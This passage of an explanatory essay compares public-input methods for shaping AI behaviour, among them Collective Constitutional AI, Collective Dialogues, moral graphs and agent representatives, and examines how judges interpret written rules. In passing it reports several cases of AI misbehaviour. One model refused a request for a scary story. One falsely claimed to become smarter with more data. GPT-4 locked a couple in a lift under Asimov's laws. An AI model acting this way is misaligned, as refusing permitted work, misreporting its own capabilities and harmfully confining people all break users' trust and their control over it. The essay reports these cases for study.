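Expert dimensions are the project's answer. If two cases differ only in the players' age and people accept different replies, then age matters. This improves on a list of unrelated examples, but it shows only the effects of dimensions that someone thought to vary, one at a time. Dimensions can also interact. For example, the wording of the terms of service may matter much more if the players are children, who may not understand what they are accepting. Testing five dimensions separately at three points each takes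 15 variants of a seed case, but testing every combination takes 3⁵, or 243. For 33 seed cases, that comes to 8,019. Caputo warns that teaching a model the relevant dimensions purely by example could require cases covering almost every possibility.

Precedents can also conflict. Chen and Zhang's procedure resolves conflicts by counting precedents, although they note that a legal conflict would call for more reasoning and deliberation. Counting would be especially risky with a repository of generated variants. If the designers set n to 10 for one dimension and 3 for another, near-copies from the first could fill most of the 15 retrieved places and outnumber variants from the second, so a setting that participants never see would decide the case. Chen and Zhang avoided this problem because their precedents were real posts and comments, but a team that combined the two methods would have to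 limit how many variants of one seed case are counted.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Caputo also discusses, offers an alternative to counting. A judge keeps the interpretations that fit past decisions well enough, then chooses the one that shows the community's law in its best moral light. This gives a conflict due attention, but it requires someone to apply general principles such as justice and fairness, which cases were meant to make more definite.

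### Choosing experts beforehand, or waiting for them to emerge

The University of Washington team decides who counts as an expert before the process starts, based on degrees, licences and professional practice. It uses experts because they know which facts matter. Most people would not realise that a company's legal position can depend on whether its advertising providers share data, and they cannot judge a variant of a case that nobody has written. The experts' power is limited because the public rates the final cases, but the experts decide which differences between cases the public sees.

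Klingefjord and colleagues rely on participants to recognise a wiser value rather than certifying some of them as experts, because organisers may overlook people who know the subject. Their approach makes more sense for a question like abortion, where some of the relevant knowledge comes from having faced the decision and no licence certifies it.

Caputo also objects to choosing experts first, arguing that it narrows the possible meanings of a case at the start and leaves out any group without a member among the experts. He proposes that the public choose principles and that a language model generate situations to test them. If people who started from different principles chose the same answer, that answer would become a fixed point for later cases. Caputo supports case-based methods in general, and he discloses that he began working with the University of Washington researchers after writing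 this in the spring of 2024.

Under Caputo's proposal, someone or something would still have to choose the dimensions. He wants the relevant similarities to emerge as the model generates many different cases, but the model has to vary some features and leave others alone. The lawyers at least had to explain their choices to each other. A model might vary whatever features its training data made prominent, and nobody would have to defend the selection.

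But professional experts have their own interests. Some in the workshops worried that AI would automate skilled work like theirs. A lawyer who prefers that a chatbot refuse to answer and recommend a lawyer may be protecting the public from bad advice, the profession from competition, or both. Feng and colleagues give no sign that these interests affected the dimensions, but including people who cannot afford a lawyer on a panel would be a sensible precaution.

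It is reasonable to rely on lawyers to know which facts matter in the game company's case. But for the girl considering an abortion, the main dispute is whether her faith is relevant, and the choice of profession could settle that before the public sees any cases. Doctors might name the stage of her pregnancy and the law where she lives, while clergy might name her denomination. If nobody named her faith, GPT-4 would never vary it. A mixed panel could name all of these facts. The team could then show people her message with and without the words "a Christian girl" and see whether they accept different replies. This would directly test whether her faith is relevant, provided that only some of the replies mentioned her church.

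## Asking people to approve written policies and statements

A developer who has collected judgments on cases still has to work out how those judgments apply to new requests. Other projects asked the public to approve text that a developer could give a model directly, such as a list of principles or a written policy. People can only approve the wording they are shown, so it matters who wrote it and how much it leaves open to interpretation.

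### Collective Constitutional AI

The OpenAI projects are usually compared with Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group in San Francisco. The project recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and who had all already heard of generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

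Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals they could not implement through training, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

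To choose among the rest, software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement backed by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would have narrowly failed, with a score of 0.72. Majority support in both groups was not enough, since 60 per cent in each would have given a score of only 0.36, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

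The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, partly so that the training method would work without changes. They acknowledge that they could have chosen a different threshold.

Such a high threshold favours uncontroversial statements. Participants voted on whether an AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and whether it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both statements failed because the groups did not agree on them. Either would have given the model a rule for choosing between two conflicting principles. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model.

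The researchers then merged similar statements by hand. They condensed ten statements about objectivity into four. They combined one of the ten, that an AI "should remain unbiased and state only proven facts", with a statement that the AI should show concern for everyone and keep its opinions to itself. The resulting principle favoured the response that "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion". It left out the requirement that facts be proven and the concern for everyone, while a separate principle covered bias.

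Anthropic's training method compares two replies, so the researchers also had to reword each statement as an instruction to choose between them. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turns a standard that a reply can meet into a quality that the model should maximize. Another principle favours the "least scary" response, and the trained model refused a request for a very scary story about death. People who didn't want a scary AI were probably not thinking of requests for scary stories.

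Some of the 75 final principles give almost no guidance. One reads "Choose the response that is most acceptable." A model applying it to the question from the girl considering an abortion would have to decide whether the reply should be acceptable to her, her pastor or her doctor, which is what people disagree about.

### What the trained model showed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. But its match with the opinions of every American political group was two to three percentage points lower, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

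People who chatted with both models noticed little difference. The only significant gap was 22 points on a rating of harmlessness, which the paper's table labels "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model did better. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means raters would prefer one model about 53 per cent of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that none of these tests measures whether the model follows its principles. Their evidence for that is a set of example conversations, many of them from prompts that two of the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the models. Some of the answers fit the principles well. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view.

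Other examples are less convincing. One public principle discourages giving information without high confidence that it is valid. Asked whether it agreed, the public model endorsed accuracy but then objected that withholding information "simply due to lower confidence" could limit transparency, and the researchers count this answer as agreement.

The researchers also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it becomes smarter with more data. The researchers link this answer to a principle about learning from mistakes. The other model replied that new experiences do not change it, which is closer to the truth. Participants who wanted an AI to learn from its mistakes presumably wanted it to actually improve rather than just say that it does.

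In 2025 *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. It also cited earlier research in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, but specific principles gave finer control over its behavior.

### From a public dialogue to a written policy

The Collective Dialogues team, which OpenAI funded, asked about narrower subjects. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports three runs of the team's process, which asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks and involved 1,500 or 1,600 people, and recruitment cost roughly $10,000 to $12,000 per run. Each run produced a policy made up of *policy clauses*, usually a sentence or two long, which participants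 could support or reject.

The process has six steps:

1. The team chooses a topic and the population it wants to consult.
2. Between 250 and 300 people join a dialogue on Remesh, an online platform for large text discussions. They read about the issue, answer open questions and vote on each other's answers.
3. Software finds the answers with the most support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turns them into 30 to 40 clauses. The team picks 7 to 15 of these for a first draft.
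4. Experts suggest changes, and the team revises the draft.
5. Another 250 to 300 people comment on the policy. The team revises it again and collects the most popular reasons for and against supporting it.
6. About 1,000 people read the policy and those reasons, then vote on each clause and on the whole.

No participant has time to vote on every answer in step 2, so software predicts most of the votes. The public's answers then pass through GPT-4, the team and the experts before anyone votes on a clause.

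In one example from the paper, GPT-4 drafted a clause instructing the AI to support its information with links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The software picked a participant's answer as the best evidence for this clause, but the answer applied only if a user clearly intended to make a health decision based on information about vaccines, a condition that GPT-4's clause left out. The participant also asked the AI to stress the importance of seeing a professional. Even so, the software scored the match at 0.8 out of 1. It multiplied this by the lowest level of agreement with the answer in any demographic group, 0.6, to get the score of 0.48 that it used to rank the clause.

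Experts sometimes made the text more specific. An early draft on medical advice mentioned "trusted sources" without defining them. Doctors pointed out that medicine has a hierarchy of evidence, so the team added a clause that ranks medical societies' guidelines first, then meta-analyses, single randomised trials, observational studies and doctors' opinions. This narrows the abstraction gap, because two models could use the clause to rank sources the same way. But the ranking came from doctors. Members of the public could comment on it before the final vote, and the team decided what to change.

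Rappler's project also relied on experts. Its consultations produced at least 95 policy ideas, but Rappler reported that language models had trouble turning such ideas into enforceable text.

The table shows the results of the final votes, in per cent.

| Policy | Overall support | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Range for single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75 | 78 | 72 | 74 | 63–81 |
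| Wars and conflicts | 81 | 85 | 79 | 77 | 76–94 |
| Vaccine information | 78 | 87 | 76 | 72 | 64–95 |

OpenAI summarised these results as over 72 per cent support for all the policy guidelines among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Two of the nine party figures are exactly 72 per cent, and all nine measure support for whole policies. Six individual clauses had less than 72 per cent support overall, so support for each was almost certainly below 72 per cent in at least one party group.

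Broad support for a policy on vaccines is still impressive in the United States. But the participants were more excited about AI than the general population, and Hispanic people were underrepresented.

### Whether an approved clause settles a request

One clause of the vaccine policy, which 77 per cent supported, reads: "In cases of contradiction between pharmaceutical company information and medical journals, prioritize medical journals."

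A 70-year-old man might ask an AI how well a vaccine works at his age. The manufacturer's website gives 94 per cent, while a journal article on patients in ordinary care gives 70 per cent. Under the clause, the AI should lead with the 70 per cent figure. Most people applying the clause would agree on this, so it works as an operational rule for this request.

But companies usually publish their trials in medical journals. If the 94 per cent comes from a published trial, both figures come from journals, and the AI can't use the clause to choose between them. The vaccine policy also contains the ranking of sources, which places a randomised trial above an observational study, so the AI should lead with 94. Under a third clause, the AI should offer a range of evidence, without a definitive answer, when there is no medical consensus. These three clauses won 77, 73 and 64 per cent support, but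 the voters did not decide which should take priority.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a directly usable policy often needs tighter language, with clear definitions and careful handling of edge cases and loopholes. They suggest further dialogues, each adding more detail. Participants would then have to understand how the clauses interact, which is harder than judging them one at a time.

A clause can be both precise and popular if it requires very little. Under the vaccine policy, the AI "should always suggest consulting with an actual medical professional", and 94 per cent supported this. Anyone can check whether a reply complies. But the clause settles only one sentence of the reply, and the man still doesn't know whether to believe 94 or 70.

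### Which groups have to agree

Collective Constitutional AI and Collective Dialogues both use bridging. To measure support across groups, Collective Constitutional AI multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, while Collective Dialogues uses the lowest level.

Suppose 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another support one statement, while 87 per cent of each group support a second. Multiplying the two groups' support puts the first statement slightly ahead, at 0.76 to 0.757, but comparing the lowest support in any group puts the second ahead, at 87 per cent to 80. Konya and colleagues also propose a formula with two adjustable settings, which can produce the overall average, the lowest figure or something in between. They regard the right choice as an open question that may depend on the situation, so making it requires drafter judgment.

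How groups are defined matters just as much. Polis groups people by how they vote, whereas Collective Dialogues used age, gender, religion, race, education and party. OpenAI reports that every Collective Dialogues session included a small number of people who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse certain questions. If these people are spread evenly across ages and parties, they lower every group's support by a few points and no group stands out, so a formula based on demographic groups would give them no special protection. Grouping by votes might reveal them, but only if the software split people into enough groups for them to form their own.

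Aligned, a project by the team Energize.AI, also looked for guidelines with strong support across polarised groups. Its algorithm resembled the one behind Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that shows readers a correction only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Requiring this kind of agreement can keep one side from imposing its rule but doesn't make the wording of the guidelines more definite.

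Inclusive.AI let participants show how strongly they felt, which a simple vote doesn't, by giving them tokens to distribute across many statements. In a simple version, 100 people might each get ten tokens to spend on ten statements. If 90 of them spread their tokens evenly, each statement gets 90. The ten who care most about one statement can put all their tokens on it, adding 100 tokens, more than the other 90 people gave it combined. OpenAI reports that participants found voting methods more democratic and fair when the methods showed how strongly people felt and gave everyone an equal say. A developer can learn from the tokens that a few people object strongly to a clause, but someone still has to rewrite the clause.

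### Several statements instead of one text

A process that allows several texts does not need wording that everyone can accept. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to condense many people's opinions into a *slate*, a short list of statements that together represent the participants. Their August 2024 trial was about how society should deal with abortion, not how an AI should answer questions about it.

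One hundred Americans described their views in their own words and rated five sample statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate a new statement and wrote statements for groups of people with similar views.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The algorithm looks for the statement that would best satisfy a group of 20 participants, measured by how satisfied the group's least satisfied member would be. It adds that statement to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search among those who remain until it has five statements.

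This procedure mathematically guarantees that if any 20 participants would all rate the same possible statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them will end up with a statement that he or she rates that highly. The same holds for every other level of the scale.

This holds because all 20 people are still available when the algorithm assigns a statement to the first of them, so it could choose the statement they share. If it chooses another, that statement must be at least as good for the least satisfied person assigned to it, and therefore for that first member of the group. So in any group of 20 with a shared view, at least one person gets a statement at least as good as the shared one, although the other 19 may get one they like less.

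The guarantee assumes that the model predicts ratings and writes statements perfectly. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

Fish and colleagues then showed the slate to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". But when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements, 78 people gave one of those two ratings. Much of the success therefore seems to come more from offering five well-written statements than from the algorithm.

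Three of the statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. This slate doesn't settle how a chatbot should answer the girl. The chatbot could show her all five positions, but she asked what she should do, not what Americans think the law should be. It could use the view with the most supporters, but that would leave out the other views the slate represents. Or it could choose the statement that seems closest to her view, but it would have to guess her view from the word "Christian".

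A slate reduces the pressure to be vague because opponents don't have to agree on one statement, which is why participants got clear statements. Fish and colleagues also require each person's whole view to be captured by a single statement. They explain that if several statements could capture it together, the slate would fill up with vague, inoffensive ones.

### Letting an AI agent speak for the participant

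Many more people could contribute to a policy if they were interviewed and AI agents then negotiated for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, began with simulated people. AI agents represented these people in 1,000 discussions and drafted policies on groups of AI agents that work together. The agents agreed at the first opportunity every time, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the policies.

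The researchers wanted to study real disagreement, so they replaced the written policy with a budget. The agents had to divide a fund among four priorities. On privacy, for example, these included limiting government surveillance and requiring consent for the use of personal data. The budget produced more varied results and more risk of dissatisfaction. Language models may be more agreeable than people, so the experiment is weak evidence about a real public. But it suggests how a written policy can satisfy people who want different things. Each can find something to like in a paragraph, whereas in a budget a larger share for one priority leaves less for the others.

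The team then recruited 746 Americans for a preregistered experiment with the budget task. Each tried three processes in random order:

| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Took part in a discussion with four AI agents playing simulated people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an interview to an AI agent, which then took part in the discussion | 6.9 |
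| Single AI | Gave an interview to a model, which set the budget using that and four simulated interviews | 6.1 |

In the first two processes, a separate model drafted the group's budget. Participants also rated both processes as fairer than the single AI, with no significant difference between the two.

Anthis and colleagues report that agent representatives closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. The agents closed only a little over half the gap when participants compared the three processes directly at the end, and about 40 per cent based on ratings given during the processes.

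In written comments, some participants felt that their agent represented their priorities accurately. But one wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another that the agent was "steamrolled". Some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion. The experiment did not include a discussion among several humans, and participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer one to having an agent.

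Another experiment with 5,947 simulated discussions measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences in numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence. People with the same views could therefore have unequal influence because of the speaking order or the choice of model. Among human participants, 80 per cent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

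### Specific wording and broad support

The clearest sign that specific text gets less support comes from *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), a later study by members of the Collective Dialogues and Case Law teams. The public approved *objectives*, which describe outcomes an AI should bring about or avoid and values it should respect. Seven mental health experts then helped write rules for the AI's behaviour that they expected would achieve those objectives.

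The researchers separated values from policies because people can share a goal and still disagree about how to reach it. Two people may both want a user in a crisis to survive but disagree about whether a blunt warning would help. If they vote on a rule about blunt warnings, they will seem to disagree about values.

Support for the objectives ranged from 96 to 98 per cent across three kinds of mental health request, and did not fall below 92 per cent in any demographic group. The researchers compare this with 76 per cent support for an earlier mental health policy and conclude that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies".

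This is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled. The two studies used different participants and drafting methods, and the later one dropped any objective with 75 per cent support or less. The earlier project had no separate mental health policy, and the 76 per cent figure matches the support for a single clause about mental health crises in its medical policy.

Nearly everyone agreed on the objectives, but the public did not vote on the more specific rules. A handful of experts decided what the objectives meant in practice by judging whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. On average, the share of experts who expected a rule to help exceeded the share who expected it to hurt by 35 percentage points, so the rules had the experts' support overall, but it was far from unanimous.

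The clauses from the 2023 policies show no simple relationship between specificity and support. Clauses ranking medical sources in the same order won 64 per cent support in the medical policy and 73 per cent in the vaccine policy. The least popular clause, at 63 per cent, was a fairly general one about sharing scientific knowledge without giving a diagnosis. A clause about updating the policy regularly averaged 85 per cent across the three policies, but it doesn't cover how the AI should reply. What a clause requires probably affects its support at least as much as how precisely it is worded.

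Researchers could isolate the effect of wording by asking a random half of a sample whether they support the clause "use trusted medical sources" and the other half whether they support the full ranking. Everyone would then choose between two replies to the man who asked about the vaccine, one leading with 94 per cent and the other with 70 per cent. If the general clause got more support but its supporters were more divided over the replies, some of its extra support would have come from people who interpreted it in different ways.

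## Using the results to guide a new conversation

The results of a public consultation affect users only when a model applies them to a message that the participants never saw. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with their moral graph by prompting GPT-4 to look up a values card before it replied. At each turn of a conversation, the model:

1. reads the conversation so far and writes short phrases that describe its moral context;
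2. matches those phrases to the contexts on the graph's arrows;
3. retrieves the winning card for the matching context;
4. works out which of the card's attentional policies apply to what the user has said;
5. writes a reply guided by those policies.

The model repeats all five steps after the user's next message, because the context may have changed. Someone who asks for advice on a hard decision may start to panic a few messages later and need a different kind of answer.

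If a parent writes that her son is bored at school, the model might describe this as "when motivation is an issue", a context in the study's graph, and retrieve the "Igniting Curiosity" card. The chatbot would then probably ask what the boy does when nobody tells him what to do. If she then writes that she is exhausted and shouts at him every evening, the model might switch to "when advising someone in distress" and a different card.

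A developer can easily inspect these steps by logging the context and the card behind each reply. A user who dislikes a reply can then find out whether the model misread her situation or followed a card she disagrees with.

But mistakes can add up. If a model chose a suitable context nine times out of ten, and each choice were independent, it would get through ten turns without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time. In practice the choices affect each other, since the chatbot's replies steer what the user says next. A parent who gets a question about hobbies will probably write about hobbies, which makes the motivation context look right even if the boy's real problem is something else.

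### The Ritalin dialogue

The paper demonstrates the method with a conversation about Ritalin, a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention disorders. One of the researchers played the parent of a boy who does not want to take it. The boy hates how the drug makes him feel and is bored at school. Later the parent feels overwhelmed, because the teachers get angry when the boy skips his dose and there seems to be no alternative.

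None of the study's three scenarios was about medicine, so the researchers also present the conversation as evidence that the cards work in new situations. They say the contexts make it easy to see why GPT-4 chose each card, and that the attentional policies clearly direct its replies.

For contrast, they show how Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered the same parent when prompted to choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. Claude first said it could not provide medical advice and suggested talking to the child's doctor. When the parent mentioned boredom, it suggested talking to the teachers too. When the parent expressed distress, it offered sympathy, suggested a second medical opinion, and said "Stay hopeful!"

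One of the principles Claude chose favours the reply that least suggests medical authority and gives no medical advice. Another favours the reply that most supports "life, liberty, and personal security". Klingefjord and colleagues argue that it is unclear whether such principles apply at these points in the conversation, or what reply they call for.

They are right about the second principle. "Liberty" could support the boy's wish to stop taking the drug or the parent's right to decide for him. He et al. included this principle in their tests of five models. In conversations where a broad and a narrow reading of it led to opposite verdicts, the verdicts the models gave without any instructions matched the broad reading. The models therefore tended to read the principle the same way, but a broad reading still does not settle whose liberty counts.

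The first principle is much clearer, because anyone can check whether a reply gives medical advice. Claude's replies plainly avoid doing so. They are dull as a result, but some of that caution suits this parent. A boy who hates how a drug makes him feel may be describing a side effect, and his doctor should hear about it. A graph built from questions about abortion, homework and a riot is unlikely to have a context for side effects, so a model that had to match the parent's message to one of the graph's contexts could choose motivation and start discussing the boy's interests.

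The comparison is also weak evidence for other reasons. It is one dialogue, and one of the method's inventors chose the topic and wrote the parent's lines. The two sides used different models with different instructions. GPT-4 was told to reason about a card before replying, while Claude had to choose from principles that Anthropic wrote for comparing pairs of replies during training. The paper's caption attributes these principles to Collective Constitutional AI, but the one about liberty comes from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, so the dialogue does not test principles that the public approved.

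A fairer test would give one model the same messages under four conditions: no guidance, a constitution, the retrieved card, and a card from a randomly chosen context. Parents could then rate the replies without knowing which condition produced each one. The random card is important because any list of concrete considerations might improve a reply, whether or not the public thought them wise.

### Two ways to train a model on the graph

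Looking up cards takes extra computation at every turn, and Klingefjord and colleagues propose two ways to build the graph into the model instead.

In the first method, a model writes several replies to a user's question. The developer identifies the moral context and retrieves the top card for it. People or a language model then rate how well each reply follows that card, and the model is trained on these ratings, as in RLHF or Constitutional AI. The main difference from Constitutional AI is that the context determines which standard applies, whereas Constitutional AI picks one at random.

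The second route uses more of the graph. A model writes a reply for every card that applies in a context, and the developer ranks the replies by their cards' positions in the graph. The developer then trains a reward model on pairs of these replies to give the one based on the wiser card a higher score.

In the earlier four-card example, with arrows from B1 and B2 to A and from A to D, PageRank's usual setting produces five training pairs. Participants judged three of them directly, and the algorithm inferred the other two, that D is wiser than B1 and B2. With the damping factor that put A above D, the reward model would learn to rank A above D, although participants judged D wiser. Training only on the arrows would avoid this but lose the indirect votes.

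Nobody rates the replies in the second route. This route relies on a wiser card leading to a better reply, but a model could write a clumsy reply from D and an excellent one from B1. The reward model would then learn to prefer the clumsy one. Raters in the first route at least read the replies, although they judge only whether a reply follows the card.

Klingefjord and colleagues expect that tying each value to a context will make a model less likely to take any one value too far. For example, if the public constitution's "least scary" principle had applied only to frightened users, the model might not have refused to write a scary story. But limiting a value this way works only if the model still recognises the contexts correctly after training. There would also be no log of contexts and cards after training, unless the developer taught the model to name the card it was following.

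The 2024 paper did not include training a model, but the researchers wrote that they were already fine-tuning one on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In *Wise AI*, posted on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Klingefjord promised an openly available model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. The team planned to generate synthetic training data from its theory of moral learning and have crowd workers evaluate the resulting model. It said one likely reason for failure was that the graph might need to be bigger than expected before it improved on existing methods.

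The grant page raised $5,550, and another source had committed $25,000. Other sources completed the funding, according to the page's final report, which gives no results and refers readers to the institute's newsletter. Neither the paper nor the grant page compares a model trained on a moral graph with any other model, so neither shows whether users would prefer one. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues listed values as attentional policies among a group of approaches they described as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations".

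### Disagreement among models that apply the same text

Retrieval and the first training route both need a person or a model to decide what a card requires. Klingefjord and colleagues say the attentional policies make it relatively easy to see which reply best follows a card. Studies that measured agreement on how to apply constitutions and specifications suggest this may be harder than they expect.

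In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, three models checked 5,000 replies against OpenAI's full specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the replies as problematic, OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 per cent. For each pair of models, the table shows how often they agreed and how often they would have agreed by chance, given each model's flagging rate.

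| Pair of models | Agreed (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 53.9 |

Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42. The researchers had generated the requests to force conflicts between values, so these rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. But these are the kinds of requests on which a developer would want the public's guidance.

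The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the text rather than mistakes. In one case, a parent asks for a home science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and the chatbot supplies one. o3 found no violation because everything in the curriculum was correct, but Claude found one because omitting two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The clinical and religious replies to the girl considering an abortion raise the same question of whether leaving something out can count as bias.

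Even when the judges agree about a rule, the specification can leave much of the reply open. One user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges passed all of the replies.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar level of agreement in work by Clifford and colleagues, who derived written principles from data on people's preferences. Different models applying the same principles agreed 73 per cent of the time.

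The choice of judge can also change how well a model appears to follow its own rules. In *BMMS* (2026), the main judge found that GPT-4o broke a firm rule in its own specification in 14 of 40 tests (35 per cent). A judge from Google found 9 violations (22.5 per cent) and one from OpenAI found 17 (42.5 per cent). The judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so these scores seem more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how often a model breaks its rules.

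Small wording changes probably explain only a little of this disagreement. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict changed after the policy was reworded in a way that should have kept its meaning. The verdict changed about 3 to 4 per cent of the time for three of the four judges and over 20 per cent for the fourth, largely because that judge sometimes failed to return a readable verdict.

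A model can change its interpretation of a rule during a conversation. Researchers put GPT-4 in charge of a lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. When told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown, the model locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe. Later, under the same laws, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm.

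Anthropic's researchers recognised this difficulty when they tried training a model on a single principle about what is good for humanity. In a passage that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes, they say that leaving the principle's interpretation "to AI systems themselves" is potentially a huge problem. They presume that a model's interpretation depends in some complex way on its training text.

### Measuring ambiguity, and whether it wins support

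Dong and colleagues measure how ambiguous a policy is by how much people disagree when applying it. They ask a varied group of raters whether the policy permits each of a set of difficult cases. Each verdict counts as 1 if the rater says the policy permits the case and 0 if not, and a case with an average verdict of x scores 4x(1 − x). The score is 0 if all raters agree, 0.36 if nine out of ten agree, and 1 if they split evenly. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

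Raters also say whether the policy prohibits each case, because a policy may neither allow nor prohibit it. For example, a rule that students cannot use AI for homework does not clearly cover a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The researchers average the answers to the two questions, so a policy also scores as ambiguous if each rater is unsure what it implies.

They used this score to test the common belief that vague wording helps people agree. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. This evidence against the belief is not decisive, because language models wrote the cases and served as the raters, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with those of real people in only one policy domain.

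### Whether more detail helps

Rewording a rule can make models agree, but He and colleagues caution that the new rule may not match what the original rule's writer intended. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a similar procedure against human ratings. The guidelines they used, for grading summaries and conversations, are narrower than an AI constitution.

An AI model split each guideline into separate criteria. Han and Kim then found the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most, and the model rewrote those, sometimes adding examples. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to about 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect, so targeting the disputed ones did help.

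But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rewriting did not clearly improve either kind of agreement on medical conversations or general chat. Models can therefore settle on a shared interpretation without coming any closer to what people think. A team that tests its rules only by asking several models to apply them could mistake this agreement for a narrower abstraction gap, even if participants would reject the interpretation.

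Worked examples can shift that interpretation. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) studied how language models judge which rules for AI agents an automatic checker could verify. Restating the criterion as a procedure barely changed how much the models disagreed. Adding a four-step decision procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples changed the results. The researchers then swapped the eight examples for eight others that were also correct, and changed nothing else. The models' consensus was right 76 per cent of the time with one set of examples and 58 per cent with the other. For the operational rules that AI agents actually follow, the extra detail brought no benefit.

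A case repository guides the model mainly through examples, so the choice of which precedents to show it could change the outcome even if the public endorsed every precedent in the repository. Participants would not normally have a say in that choice.

Longer texts also contain more qualifications that can get lost. The *BMMS* project extracted separate rules from developers' specifications to test them, and some rules lost their exceptions. One prohibition lost a clause exempting cases where obeying it would enable more severe harm, so a reply that the original text allowed would count as a violation. The moral graph study similarly lost a qualification from the woman who approved "Religious Adherence" only for fellow Christians.

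### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

In January 2024, OpenAI reported on the ten grant projects and announced a team called Collective Alignment to continue the work on public input. A year later, OpenAI introduced a major revision of its specification in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It also wrote there that it wanted much broader public input in future and had been running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

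In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the first attempt to turn public input into changes to the Spec. Tyna Eloundou, one of its four core contributors, had given feedback on the moral graph paper and supported that project through the grant programme.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They each reviewed 5 to 20 requests for which the ideal reply was a matter of opinion, instead of commenting on the Spec. Each request came with four replies. OpenAI had generated three to represent different realistic views of how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the replies, explained their choices in their own language if they wished, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own criteria.

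This task resembles the one in the Case Law project, but OpenAI used the judgments to revise a general text. To find where the Spec and the public differed, it built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four replies according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

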